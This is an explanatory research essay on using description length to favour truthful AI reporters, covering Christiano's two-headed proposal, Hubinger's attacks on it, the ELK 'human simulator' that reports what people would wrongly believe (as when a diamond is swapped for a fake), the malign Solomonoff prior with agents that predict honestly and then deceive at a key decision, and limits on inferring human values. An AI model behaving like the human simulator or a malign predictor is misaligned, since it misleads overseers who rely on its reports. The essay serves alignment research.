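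3. Specify the rest of the world model, considering only versions that make the two heads agree on the data set. Without the condition, this would take another N/2 bits.

If the condition saved nothing, the total would be N + 11,000 bits, which is worse than either original model. But agreement is rare. The instrumental head reports what the people in the world model say, and step 2 has left those people unspecified. The heads agree only if the people added in step 3 use language correctly. Christiano assumes that people chosen at random would do so with a probability of about 2^(−10,000), the same as for an intended head chosen at random. The condition then saves 10,000 bits:

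(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This equals the length of the instrumental model. The original intended model contained two descriptions of what words mean, one in its head and one in the people it simulated. The condition lets us infer much of the second description from the first.

The result depends on the assumed probability of agreement. Christiano notes that a random world model might be a better source of correct language than a random short program. His extreme example is a simulation that follows physics from the Big Bang until creatures with language take over the world. If agreement had a probability of 2^(−4,000), the repair would save only 4,000 bits and the total would be N + 7,000.

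A reader of Hubinger's analysis raised a different doubt, that requiring the heads to give identical answers might amount to drawing one head twice. Drawing two heads separately and keeping only matching pairs would square each function's probability. A 10,000-bit function would then be weighted like a 20,000-bit one, strengthening the preference for short heads. Hubinger replied that this happens if step 2 specifies the world model and step 3 the heads. In the intended arrangement, step 2 specifies two different heads but leaves the people unspecified, and step 3 specifies people whose answers make the two heads agree.

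### Why the repair can only produce a tie

Requiring the heads to agree can't save more bits than the intended head contains, which is about 10,000. One way to make them agree is to build a copy of the intended head into the part of the world model that produces people's answers. At least about one version of the world model in 2^10,000 therefore meets the condition, however many questions the data set contains. Christiano concludes that the repair can remove the bias towards the instrumental model but can't create one towards the intended model.

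Christiano also remarks that a plain simplicity prior could have found the same compression. A single program could contain both heads, half of the world model, and a loop that searches for completions of the model that make the heads agree. It would also need a number specifying which completion to use. The program would take about N + 1,000 bits plus a constant for the loop. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time, so by that measure the intended behaviour already has a description almost as short as the instrumental model's in his example.

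But this is a property-encoding program, and it would have to solve an enormous search problem each time it answered a question. Christiano's repair moves the search from the run budget to the search budget, so the learner does it during training and the finished program contains only the result. He acknowledged that a simplicity prior might achieve the compression even with a limit on running time, but he saw no general way to do it.

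The search would still require a lot of computation from the learner. A neural network also consists of adjustable numbers instead of program text, and one reader asked what it means to use bits when training changes those numbers gradually. Christiano's version for networks replaces length with the squared distance of the numbers from their starting values. Penalizing that distance is equivalent to measuring length with a code based on a normal distribution. The score also has a term for the bits saved, which depends on every possible way of completing the network.

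Calculating that term from scratch would require a new round of training after each small change. Christiano hoped to avoid this by alternating updates between the two parts of the network, since the best completion should change slowly. He called the algorithm very much a work in progress and thought few of its details would hold up.

### A second labelling process

To break the tie in favour of the intended model, the designer needs data that count against the instrumental one. Correctly labelled cases of blackmail could provide this, but some process has to produce the labels, and the learner could select a model that predicts that process instead. The process can't supply examples of mistakes it doesn't notice, so the data won't count against that model for repeating them.

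Christiano proposes using two labelling processes. In the simple one, a person on the scene answers the questions. In the complex one, investigators collect camera footage, statements from many people and computer records, and work out the best answer with the help of AI systems. They can also label imaginary situations generated by a model. The small data set contains only questions that the simple process answers correctly. The large one adds cases where the complex process revealed a mistake in the simple one's answer, perhaps a tenth as many as the small set contains.

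The two heads must agree on the small data set, but only the first has to match the answers in the large one. There are three candidates for each head. Christiano supposes that the intended head takes 10,000 bits, a predictor of the simple process takes 1,000 and a predictor of the complex process takes 2,000.

| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
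| Intended | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Intended | Complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Intended | Intended | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Complex | Simple | at least 2,000 | at most 1,000 | at least N + 1,000 |
| Complex | Complex | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Complex | Intended | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Simple | Any | | | does not fit the large data set |

When both heads are the same, the program needs only one copy, and requiring them to agree excludes nothing. The first row is the pair that Christiano wants. Its advantage depends on both parts of the proposal. Without the agreement condition, the complex predictor would win, with N + 2,000 bits against N + 10,000.

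The fourth row is the least certain. A predictor of the complex process and a predictor of the simple one would usually agree, since the investigators mostly confirm what the person on the scene said. Christiano argues that their agreement is therefore unsurprising and saves few bits. If it saved more than 1,000 bits, this pair would be shorter than the intended pair.

The complex predictor must also be longer than the simple one. Christiano's main reason to expect this is that the complex process uses AI systems as large as the model being trained. A program can't easily simulate other programs of its own size, so it would need a less direct method, such as working out the equilibrium of a game among them. His biggest concern was that the simple predictor might need equally complicated methods to run efficiently. He called the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

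The large data set will still contain some mistakes, and Christiano aims to remove those that the model itself could identify. Suppose a labeller counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden behind another. If the model has no information about the hidden chair, neither head predicts the error, so the error gives the instrumental model no advantage. If the model represents the chair and can predict that the labeller will miss it, the label favours the instrumental model. Christiano suggests asking the model for competing answers and explanations, and recording a judgment only when people are confident that one answer is better.

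### Any property for the bits that state it

Hubinger examined the first part of the proposal, the agreement condition, as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a prior and a version of the intended model. The attacker then looks for an unintended model with at least as much weight under that prior.

The attacker can exploit the condition because the program specifies its own heads. Suppose the first head gives the answer, and the second gives the same answer if the rest of the program passes some check and a different answer otherwise. The heads then agree exactly when the check passes. A program can therefore impose any property on the bits in step 3, and only the statement of the property adds to its length. This is the search bound, K(x) ≤ K(P) + c, applied to parts of a program.

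Hubinger calls one attack composition with consistency. The instrumental model leaves the whole world model to step 3 and requires that the statements deduced from it never contradict each other. Very few random world models meet this requirement, which is short to state, so it could save an enormous number of bits. In response, the defender can add the same requirement to the intended model, along with the original condition that the truthful and human answers agree.

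This patch works only if agreement saves 10,000 bits beyond those already saved by consistency, because the intended model has 10,000 more bits in its heads. If a consistent world model already has to get some of its language right, agreement might save only 6,000 more bits, which would leave the intended model 4,000 bits longer than the instrumental one. The intended head can't benefit from the consistency requirement, because step 2 specifies the head before that requirement applies. Hubinger suggests using several rounds of conditions, with consistency imposed before the program specifies the intended head. He had not fully worked this out, and he warned that it could be extremely difficult to implement.

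Dataset conditioning is a more serious problem for Christiano's version. Since the heads only have to agree on the training data, a program can use the condition to extract information from those data. For example, its check could require the world model to predict the second half of every training video from the first. Any world model that passes must be very good, so this short check might replace most of the trillion bits. The intended model can use the check too. But the check may already determine how the people in the videos speak, in which case requiring agreement would save almost no bits and the intended model would remain about 10,000 bits longer.

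Hubinger's fix is to check the heads on all possible inputs instead of only the training data. A program that exploits real videos must then contain a test for which inputs are real, and that test might be about as long as the world model.

However, a program may have a shortcut if the training data include digitally signed documents. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can verify it with the matching public key, so a short program can recognize signed documents and apply its check only to those. Nobody can run through every possible input, so in practice a second system would look for inputs on which the heads disagree. The attack works again if this system can copy signed documents from the data. It fails if the system never sees the data, because the system then can't produce a signed document, but training it without data may be impossible in practice.

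A smaller difficulty affects both versions. The program must specify which of its parts belong to step 2 and which to step 3, and the defender's calculation includes no bits for this. Hubinger thinks networks that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to their size, might solve this.

### Worlds without difficult events and people without understanding

Event avoidance leaves both heads as intended but changes the people in the world model. Describing what people would do if they lived for a million years might take far more bits than describing people who never choose to live that long. No one in the training data lives that long, so the altered people still fit the data. The resulting program would answer truthfully according to its world model, but the world model would be wrong about what could happen.

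Christiano suggested treating the intended head's answers as fixed when training adjusts the world model to reduce disagreement, so that a simpler world would bring less of an advantage. Hubinger found a version of this idea for randomly chosen programs and calculated that it improves the intended model's position by a factor of two. He noted that some events might be complicated enough to outweigh this improvement. He suspected that repeating the procedure could increase the factor, but he had not done the analysis. One of the procedure's steps is also probably impossible with neural networks.

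The last attack depends on a detail of checking all inputs. People can't answer every question correctly, so a truthful head and a head that predicts their answers shouldn't always agree. The intended model must therefore test whether the people in its world model should be able to understand a question, and require agreement only on questions that pass. Hubinger points out that if those people understand nothing, or have "rocks for brains", no question passes, so the requirement is met without the heads ever having to agree.

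Such people can't produce the labellers' answers, and the finished program won't contain them, but being able to describe them is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose describing them takes 50 bits. A condition can't save more bits than the shortest way of meeting it takes, so agreement now saves at most 50 bits instead of 10,000. The intended model's total is therefore at least N + 10,950.

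Hubinger judged this problem essentially fatal to the version that checks all inputs, just as dataset conditioning seems fatal to the version that checks only the training data. He proposed a test that doesn't refer to the people in the world model, which might, for instance, select questions about basic facts. He thought a short definition of "basic" shouldn't be hard to find, but he didn't provide one.

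### Whether a question has one honest answer

The comparison so far has assumed that each question has a single truthful answer. Another reader of Hubinger's analysis objected that open questions, such as "How should I go about designing a chair?", have more than one. To answer an open question, a program must determine what is true and then choose which truths to mention, and the right choice depends on what the person asking cares about. A head that always made the same choice as the labeller would need something close to a prediction of the labeller.

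Recording which honest answer the labeller chose also takes bits. If each question has four equally honest answers, each choice takes 2 bits, so 5,000 choices take 10,000 bits, as many as Christiano's whole intended head. A model of the labeller could predict many of these choices.

Christiano replied that training shouldn't reward reproducing the labeller's words. People would compare two answers, and the learner would only have to avoid clearly worse ones. This would loosen the agreement condition. He expected a program that answers factual questions truthfully to provide a basis for the rest, for example by supplying facts to a debate about which answer is more useful. Hubinger was more optimistic that a model trained on closed questions would handle open ones.

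The reader was not fully persuaded, because deciding which of two answers is better also depends on human values. A program could therefore predict the judge instead of the labeller. The replies weaken the objection more for questions about how many chairs are in a room than for questions about how to design one.

A commenter on Christiano's original proposal doubted that a "real" answer is anything other than a human one. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of honest answering, but argued that it still clearly differs from imitating human answers, because people can be mistaken or manipulated. If an intruder enters a data centre and alters the surveillance records, the answer "no one entered the data centre" is wrong, even if every labeller would give it. The commenter replied that "no one" could reasonably mean "no unauthorized person", so some cases would remain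 ambiguous.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set most of these cases aside in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They count an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong about something concrete and the model has the information to give a better one.

### A translation that grows with the predictor

The original comparison assumed that the instrumental model reuses people already in the world model. Christiano and colleagues drop this assumption because a program could also contain its own description of how people reason. If this description is short enough, preventing the reuse would not help.

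"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People label only the cases they can follow. The intended model is a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's representation of events into human concepts. The instrumental model is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

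A related argument by Christiano shows which lengths matter. Let s be a history of the world in human terms and s′ a history in the predictor's terms. The human model consists of a prior P over histories and a function O that gives the footage each history would produce. The predictor has its own versions, P′ and O′. Let c be the translation from s′ to s. Given some footage, the two reporters work as follows:

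- The direct translator uses P′ and O′ to infer s′, applies c, and answers from the result.
- The human simulator uses P and O to infer s, and answers from that.

Once the predictor is available, the direct translator's extra length is mainly the length of c, and the human simulator's is mainly the length of P and O. Both also need the rules for answering a question from a history in human terms.

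Description length at first seems to favour the direct translator, which only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept. The human simulator also needs the relations among the concepts and a method of inference. The designer could increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for a narrow set of questions, such as where diamonds are. The direct translator would then need only a few concepts, while the human simulator would still need most of the human model to answer well.

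The advantage may disappear as the predictor grows, because the human model stays the same length while c has to connect human concepts to an increasingly large and unfamiliar system. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room. The translation may be simple if the predictor represents rigid bodies, but it becomes progressively longer if the predictor represents molecules, atoms or fields, and they see no obvious upper limit on its length. They admit that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but add that the inner workings of existing neural networks already look complicated enough to make a long translation plausible.

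The earlier two-headed repair probably doesn't solve this version of the problem. Christiano compared a program that specifies c with one that specifies the human model, while using the fact that both models describe the same world to save bits. He argued that people may arrive at their model of the world by looking for simple models that predict well, which would give the human model a short description. He saw no such reason to expect c to be short, though he was not very confident in this argument.

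### A translation in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues make the comparison more precise with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. All other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor follows individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a kind that stays still or a kind that moves diagonally.

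The human simulator needs the rules that people use for these objects, while the direct translator needs the pattern of cells that corresponds to each object. The glider, a moving pattern in Conway's Game of Life, fits in a 3 by 3 square, so nine bits are enough to record it. But suppose there are five kinds of object, each corresponding to an irregular pattern of a million cells, and the human rules take 5,000 bits. The patterns then take about five million bits, a thousand times as many as the rules. The translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns, while the rules grow more slowly.

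This proportional growth requires patterns with little regularity. Instead of storing the cells of a pattern, such as a moving object, a translator can also state how the pattern behaves and search for one that behaves that way. By the search bound, this adds little more than the length of the statement, although the search may be slow and may return a different pattern with the same behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues propose something similar for reporters in general. A reporter could include the statement that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkling and occur in the Earth's mantle, and the learner would look for a feature of the predictor that matches these facts. A few facts might be enough to identify diamonds, so this reporter could be shorter than a complete human model. But a human simulator's answers also match what people believe about diamonds, so the search may return the human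 simulator unless the statement excludes it.

One objection to the length argument is that the human model might grow too. Labellers could have AI assistants that taught them more as computation increased, so a human simulator would have to describe increasingly well-informed people. Christiano agreed that this applies to some extent, but he thought there might be a fixed limit to the complexity of what people can work out, even with help. He also expected the assistants to share most of their parts with the predictor, so describing them would add little to what the predictor already contained.

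### Attempts to make the human simulator longer

Another proposal is to reward reporters that shorten the description of the predictor. A direct translator gives sensible answers only with a predictor whose internal states have the right meanings, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. Knowing that the direct translator works therefore saves more bits, because it rules out many more predictors.

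This saving can't exceed the length of the predictor. A predictor based on the Game of Life may track a huge number of cells, but its rules take only a few lines, so the saving is small, while the translator may take millions of bits. An unintended reporter can get the same reward by storing a description of the correct predictor and giving nonsensical answers when paired with any other. This takes few extra bits if the predictor is easy to describe.

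In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, held a competition for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe how unintended reporters could defeat the main types of proposal. Some proposals, for instance, tried to recognize a human simulator by checking whether it helped predict other human behaviour. A scrambled simulator could give the same answers without helping with those predictions. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but if direct translation is much longer and slower, a preference for short, fast programs still selects the scrambled simulator. The counterexample therefore depends on the original argument about length and a similar one about speed.

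One type of proposal used description length directly, by compressing the predictor's state into a short code that is sufficient to answer a set of questions but not to reconstruct the footage. The hope was that truthful reporting would still work from this code, while a human simulator would lose the footage it needs.

The counterexample places the human simulator inside the compressor. The compressor predicts the probability a person would assign to each possible state of the world, treating states as different only if they lead to different answers to the questions. It then uses the most efficient code for those probabilities. This code can be shorter than any that supports direct translation, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that has no meaning for people. It also reproduces the person's mistakes. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether such a compressor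 could run in practice, since the most straightforward version would have to go through every possible world. It expected the best practical compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

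## Inferring a person's behaviour and values from the shortest description

The instrumental model predicts what a person would say when the designer wanted the truth, but in other projects the designer wants a model of the person. With a precise definition of someone's behaviour, one could ask what that person would decide after much more thought. A description of the person's values would specify what an AI system should aim for. Description length looks useful for both tasks because it picks one program out of the many that fit a finite record of behaviour.

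### The person as the shortest program

Suppose a designer records everything a person sees, hears and types in a room for several days. The designer then defines the person as the shortest program that produces the typed replies from what the person saw and heard. The designer hopes that this program works something like the person's mind, so that it also answers new questions as the person would.

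Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, objected that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of the person may consist mainly of that description. Suppose the laws and starting state of the universe take 10,000 bits, and specifying where and when to find the keyboard takes another 1,000. A separate model of the person's brain might take billions of bits. The 11,000-bit program reproduces the record, but it doesn't give the designer a model of the person alone. It also has no obvious way to take in a question that the person was never asked. It could ignore its input and print whatever the person typed next in the simulated history.

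The shortest program might also rely on a second agent with far more computing power, which simulates the person and reports the result. This agent could change the simulated surroundings without the person noticing, and so control the result. If it worked out that others were trying to define human behaviour in this way, it would have a reason to interfere. Christiano thought a different complexity measure or a more specific model of computation might solve some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

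### Agents inside short programs

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano applied the idea of an interfering agent to the simplicity prior over all programs, known as the universal or Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a fuller version of the argument. "Malign" means that agents with goals of their own control a substantial part of the prior's predictions.

Xu starts with an imaginary version of Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters in this language. Python's `exec` command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python, does it in 66, and the saving grows with the length of the program. Nearly every shortest program would therefore use `exec`. If the altered language had security features that ordinary Python lacks, these programs would bypass them.

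Another universe could provide a similar detour. To predict what a person types, a program can simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It can also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe has simpler laws, this last program may be the shortest. The argument that its inhabitants would interfere has four premises:

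1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life develops.
2. Some of the inhabitants have long-term goals, gain control of much of their universe and discover its laws.
3. They realize that events in their universe affect the simplicity prior, and that people elsewhere use this prior to make decisions they care about.
4. They can work out which of these events a short program would read as its output, and they can control them.

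Such agents could predict accurately for as long as necessary and then give a false prediction at an important decision.

Xu estimates that a program for such a universe could take about 16 bytes. This allows up to 6 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for a rule that reads the output from one cell. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. He thinks the observations of someone using the prior to make an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information. Specifying the universe would then take up only a tiny part of any program that fits those observations.

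The agents also gain by specializing. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine on which the agents' own universe has a short description, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Agents who ignore all other cases can make their predictions 10⁹ to 10¹² times as probable in the cases they care about, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. A designer could remove the 20 to 30 bits that depend on the machine by letting precise historical data determine which machine to use. The agents would then have to simulate that history in detail to know which machine to target.

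These numbers are guesses. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the least certain, because nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligent life. But the conclusion needs only one suitable universe, and that universe's program only has to be simpler than other programs that predict equally well.

### Would the agents succeed?

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then switch to a false prediction without containing an instruction to switch. In Xu's account, the program contains only the laws of a universe, and the agents who develop there devise the strategy themselves. The deception therefore doesn't require the extra bits for a switch instruction that would make an honest program shorter.

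Agents would find it harder to control the output, because the simplest way to read a sequence from the Game of Life is to record one cell from the first step, when no agents exist. A rule that reads a cell at every step may also be too fast for anyone to control. Christiano replies that the intended program faces a similar difficulty, since it has to pick out a particular keyboard from a particular date. Some very large numbers also have short descriptions, so a rule that starts reading late may need few extra bits.

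The agents also never see the output. Two programs can simulate the same universe and write opposite digits, and nothing inside the universe reveals which is running. The agents would have to guess, and they might reasonably refuse to spend resources on a guess they can never check. Christiano thinks a guess is enough. An ordinary camera matches only a tiny share of the possible reading rules, because its builders weren't trying to match any. Agents who deliberately aim at the likeliest rules should match a far larger share.

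Agents with conflicting goals might cancel each other out. But each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision. A hundred equally influential universes could also each act with a probability of 1%. It is less clear whether interfering would be worth the effort, since the agents would have to simulate other universes and could use that computation for things they value. They would also have no reason to interfere if everyone else had already decided the prior was malign and stopped using it.

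In a review of Xu's essay, the researcher John Wentworth saw the real problem in worlds that contain the predictor or react to its predictions. He pointed out that Solomonoff's theorem seems to rule out lasting influence, since agents who distort the predictions lose their weight as data accumulate. But the theorem assumes a computable world, so it doesn't apply to these cases.

Christiano replied that the agents could predict honestly except on important decisions for which no feedback arrives. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the total squared error, and one disastrous prediction adds at most 1 to that total. This matters for the attempt to define a person, because nobody can check what the person would have decided after a thousand years of thought.

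Another sceptical essay, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, questions whether the agents could understand the prior, since they live in a computable universe and the prior is uncomputable. The malign prior argument therefore depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem usually differ greatly in efficiency.

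Christiano thinks the effect is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. It arises when a learner is much weaker than the agents in its hypotheses, a situation designers have other reasons to avoid. Vanessa Kosoy, who also reviewed the essay, thinks the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations. An ordinary description of the world needs extra bits to specify where those observations occur. A hypothesis in which someone is simulating the learner needs fewer, since the simulators would have chosen the learner's point of view. Kosoy says the learner wouldn't have to run the simulators' universe, because it could reason about what they would probably do.

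### Dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward

Even without interference, a program that reproduces a person's behaviour also reproduces their mistakes. Someone who loses a chess game didn't necessarily want to lose. To help such a person, an AI system has to separate what they want from how well they pursue it.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour. These methods usually assume that people choose the best action, or that they depart from it only at random. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a 2018 conference paper, consider what happens without such an assumption. They use three terms:

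- A **policy**, π, gives the action that the person takes in each situation.
- A **reward function**, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation.
- A **planner**, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help distinguish between compatible pairs.

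A very small example shows how little this knowledge reveals. Someone offers a person a cigarette, and the person can accept or refuse. The person accepts. To keep the list finite, suppose that accepting has a reward of 1, 0 or −1 and that refusing always has a reward of 0. The person then likes smoking, doesn't care, or dislikes it. A planner assigns an action to each of these three cases, so there are eight planners:

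| Likes smoking (1) | Doesn't care (0) | Dislikes smoking (−1) | Rewards that fit the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | accept | 1, 0, −1 |
| accept | accept | refuse | 1, 0 |
| accept | refuse | refuse | 1 |
| accept | refuse | accept | 1, −1 |
| refuse | accept | accept | 0, −1 |
| refuse | refuse | accept | −1 |
| refuse | accept | refuse | 0 |
| refuse | refuse | refuse | none |

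Of the 24 possible pairs, 12 correctly predict the person's behaviour, and each reward appears in exactly four of them. For example, a friend who thinks the person is addicted and would rather not smoke has chosen the planner in the first row with a reward of −1, while someone who thinks the person simply enjoys smoking might choose the second row with a reward of 1.

More generally, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, even if only by ignoring the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss. Observing the person can't rule that reward function out.

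### Why simplicity does not settle the choice

One would normally add a preference for simple hypotheses at this point. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that three degenerate pairs are always within a constant number of bits of the shortest compatible pair:

- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It comes with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
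- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's.
- The indifferent planner produces the person's policy whatever the reward is, and its reward function is zero everywhere.

In the example, the greedy planner with a reward of 1 is in the second or third row, depending on how it breaks ties. The anti-greedy planner with a reward of −1 is in the fifth or sixth row, and the indifferent planner with a reward of 0 is in the first.

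The proof uses the fact that the policy can be computed from any compatible pair, and each degenerate pair from the policy:

1. Applying p to R gives π. The instruction to do this takes a fixed number of bits, a, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a for every compatible pair.
2. A short program turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares rewards. If this step takes at most b bits, the degenerate pair has a complexity of at most K(π) + b.
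3. Together, these bounds give at most K(p, R) + a + b. This holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest.

The constant c is large enough to cover these operations. Its size depends on the machine, and Mindermann and Armstrong call a language reasonable only if c is small.

The pair that the designer wants, (p, R), also has an exact opposite, (−p, −R). For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the signs of all rewards before applying p. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so both pairs produce the same behaviour. Describing the reversal takes a constant number of bits, and a second reversal restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. Description length therefore hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

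An assistant that adopted the greedy pair would consider every mistake intentional and help the person make it. With the anti-greedy pair, the assistant would conclude that the person always takes the worst action and try to prevent everything the person does. The indifferent pair would give the assistant no reason to do anything.

### Is the reasonable pair more complex?

Under the theorem, the degenerate pairs can still be longer than the pair the designer wants. Suppose that a person's real planner takes 900,000 bits and the real reward function 100,000, and that no shorter program produces the policy. This is plausible in principle, since a goal is often much easier to describe than the behaviour it leads to. If c is 50, the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,050 bits. The greedy pair could come this close if its reward function contained the real planner and reward function and used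 them to calculate which action earns a 1. MDL would still select the reasonable pair, which takes 1,000,000 bits.

Mindermann and Armstrong therefore need a separate argument that a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, contains much information that the policy doesn't. If it contains 10,000 extra bits, the degenerate pairs are at least 9,950 bits shorter. They offer this argument as an informal conjecture with mostly qualitative support. A formal definition of "reasonable" would already solve most of the problem.

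Their first consideration is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this bias is in every situation and account for, for instance, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy is complicated too, because it includes what each person would pay in each case. The complexity of biases therefore shows that the reasonable pair is long, but not that it is longer than the policy.

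People disagree about which behaviour is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In experiments on a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect the values people report. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that a particular decomposition contains information about the culture, personality and recent history of whoever makes it.

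This only partly supports the conjecture. Singling out one of a million defensible decompositions takes about 20 bits, which may be less than c. If the designer would accept any of them, only the shortest matters. Because people disagree, a typical reasonable pair probably contains extra information, but the simplest one might contain little.

Their last consideration is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and haven't found one. Economists often use revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want, but this implies that people who fail wanted to fail. Mindermann and Armstrong call the long search indicative, not a proof. The lack of success is fairly weak evidence about description length, because a short program can exist even if no one can find it.

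### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and how rational they are, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set that would let a learner infer the rest from data.

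In the cigarette example, a designer might assume that people accept what they like and refuse what they dislike. That assumption leaves only the second and third rows and eliminates every pair in which the person dislikes smoking. It also eliminates the addict who wants to stop, who may need help most.

The common assumption of noisy rationality, that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, has a similar weakness. Under this assumption, a person accepts a cigarette 73% of the time if accepting has a reward of 1, and 27% of the time if the reward is −1. After 100 accepted cigarettes, a reward of 1 is about 10⁴³ times better supported than a reward of −1. A compulsion would produce the same record, so the method treats a repeated mistake as extremely strong evidence of what the person values.

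Mindermann and Armstrong see promise in methods that start by modelling people as noisily rational and then adjust the planner to fit systematic errors. They are less hopeful about treating biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. That approach would provide a prior over planners, but it seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

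### Evidence beyond behaviour

Asking people what they want does not by itself solve this problem, because speaking is another action in this framework. If the smoker says "I want to quit", the sentence becomes part of the policy, and every degenerate pair reproduces it. Under the greedy pair, for instance, the smoker says it because they enjoy saying it. The sentence is evidence that the smoker wants to quit only if the designer assumes that people usually mean what they say, which is a normative assumption.

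The theorem doesn't cover data that could show how a person reached a decision, such as recordings of brain activity. These recordings would play the same role as the partly sorted lists that distinguish merge sort from other sorting programs. If they showed the person comparing options over a long period, neither the indifferent planner nor the greedy one would match that process, even though both match the resulting action.

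Recordings would probably not remove every ambiguity, because they don't label which signal represents reward. If one signal rises before the person accepts, a program can describe it as an expected benefit or, with the sign reversed, as an expected harm that the person seeks out. The designer would still need a reason to prefer the first description, such as a link between the signal and experiences that people call pleasant.

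### Does a gap of a few bits matter?

The theorem allows the reasonable pair and its opposite to differ in length by up to c bits, and even a small difference could be enough to favour the reasonable pair. A designer who takes the shortest pair would choose it if it were just one bit shorter. One bit would also be enough for an assistant that averages over reward functions according to their weights. If R has twice the weight of −R, their average is R/3, which ranks all actions exactly as R does. Adding the zero reward function doesn't change this ranking.

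But the difference can just as easily favour the wrong pair. Two minus signs take 16 bits in Python, which would make the pair without them about 65,000 times as probable. Which pair needs the minus signs depends on how the language represents goals. The reasonable pair may be shorter if the language's built-in search looks for the highest number, and the reversed pair may be shorter if it looks for the lowest. More observations of behaviour can't correct the choice, because both pairs predict every action equally well.

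## Charging for running time, circuit size or length of explanation

The human simulator can be shorter than the direct translator because a description of how people reason stays the same length while the translation grows. A designer could penalize something other than program length and still select the program with the lowest penalty among those that fit the data. Any such penalty counts against some unintended programs, but another unintended program can still have the lowest penalty and be selected.

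### Reusing the predictor's inferences

A human simulator may have to draw inferences across the whole human model to answer even one question, while a direct translator can read off results that the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing or limiting the computation a reporter uses.

Under a charge for running time, the translator has the advantage of using the predictor's inferences without repeating them. The simulator has to do its own inference in the human model. It can't do this exactly, because the world contains problems that take exponentially long to solve, so it does its best with the computation it has, and its answers improve as that computation grows. The result would be different if the simulator took a fixed time per question. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to read a great many of them to answer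 almost any question, while the human model stays the same size. A fixed-time simulator would therefore be faster than the translator once the predictor was large enough, and charging for running time would fail for the same reason as charging for length.

A reader asked why this reuse wouldn't also shorten the translator. Christiano replied that reuse can't save more bits than the human model's complexity. If that model takes ten billion bits, reuse saves at most that many, however large the predictor is. But it can save as much computation time as a simulator would spend on inference in the human model, and that time grows with the size of the computers.

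A penalty on running time has to be steep to matter here. Levin complexity and the speed priors add only one bit each time the running time doubles, so a translator that ran 100 times faster than a simulator would gain less than seven bits. A penalty proportional to running time would give the translator a much larger advantage.

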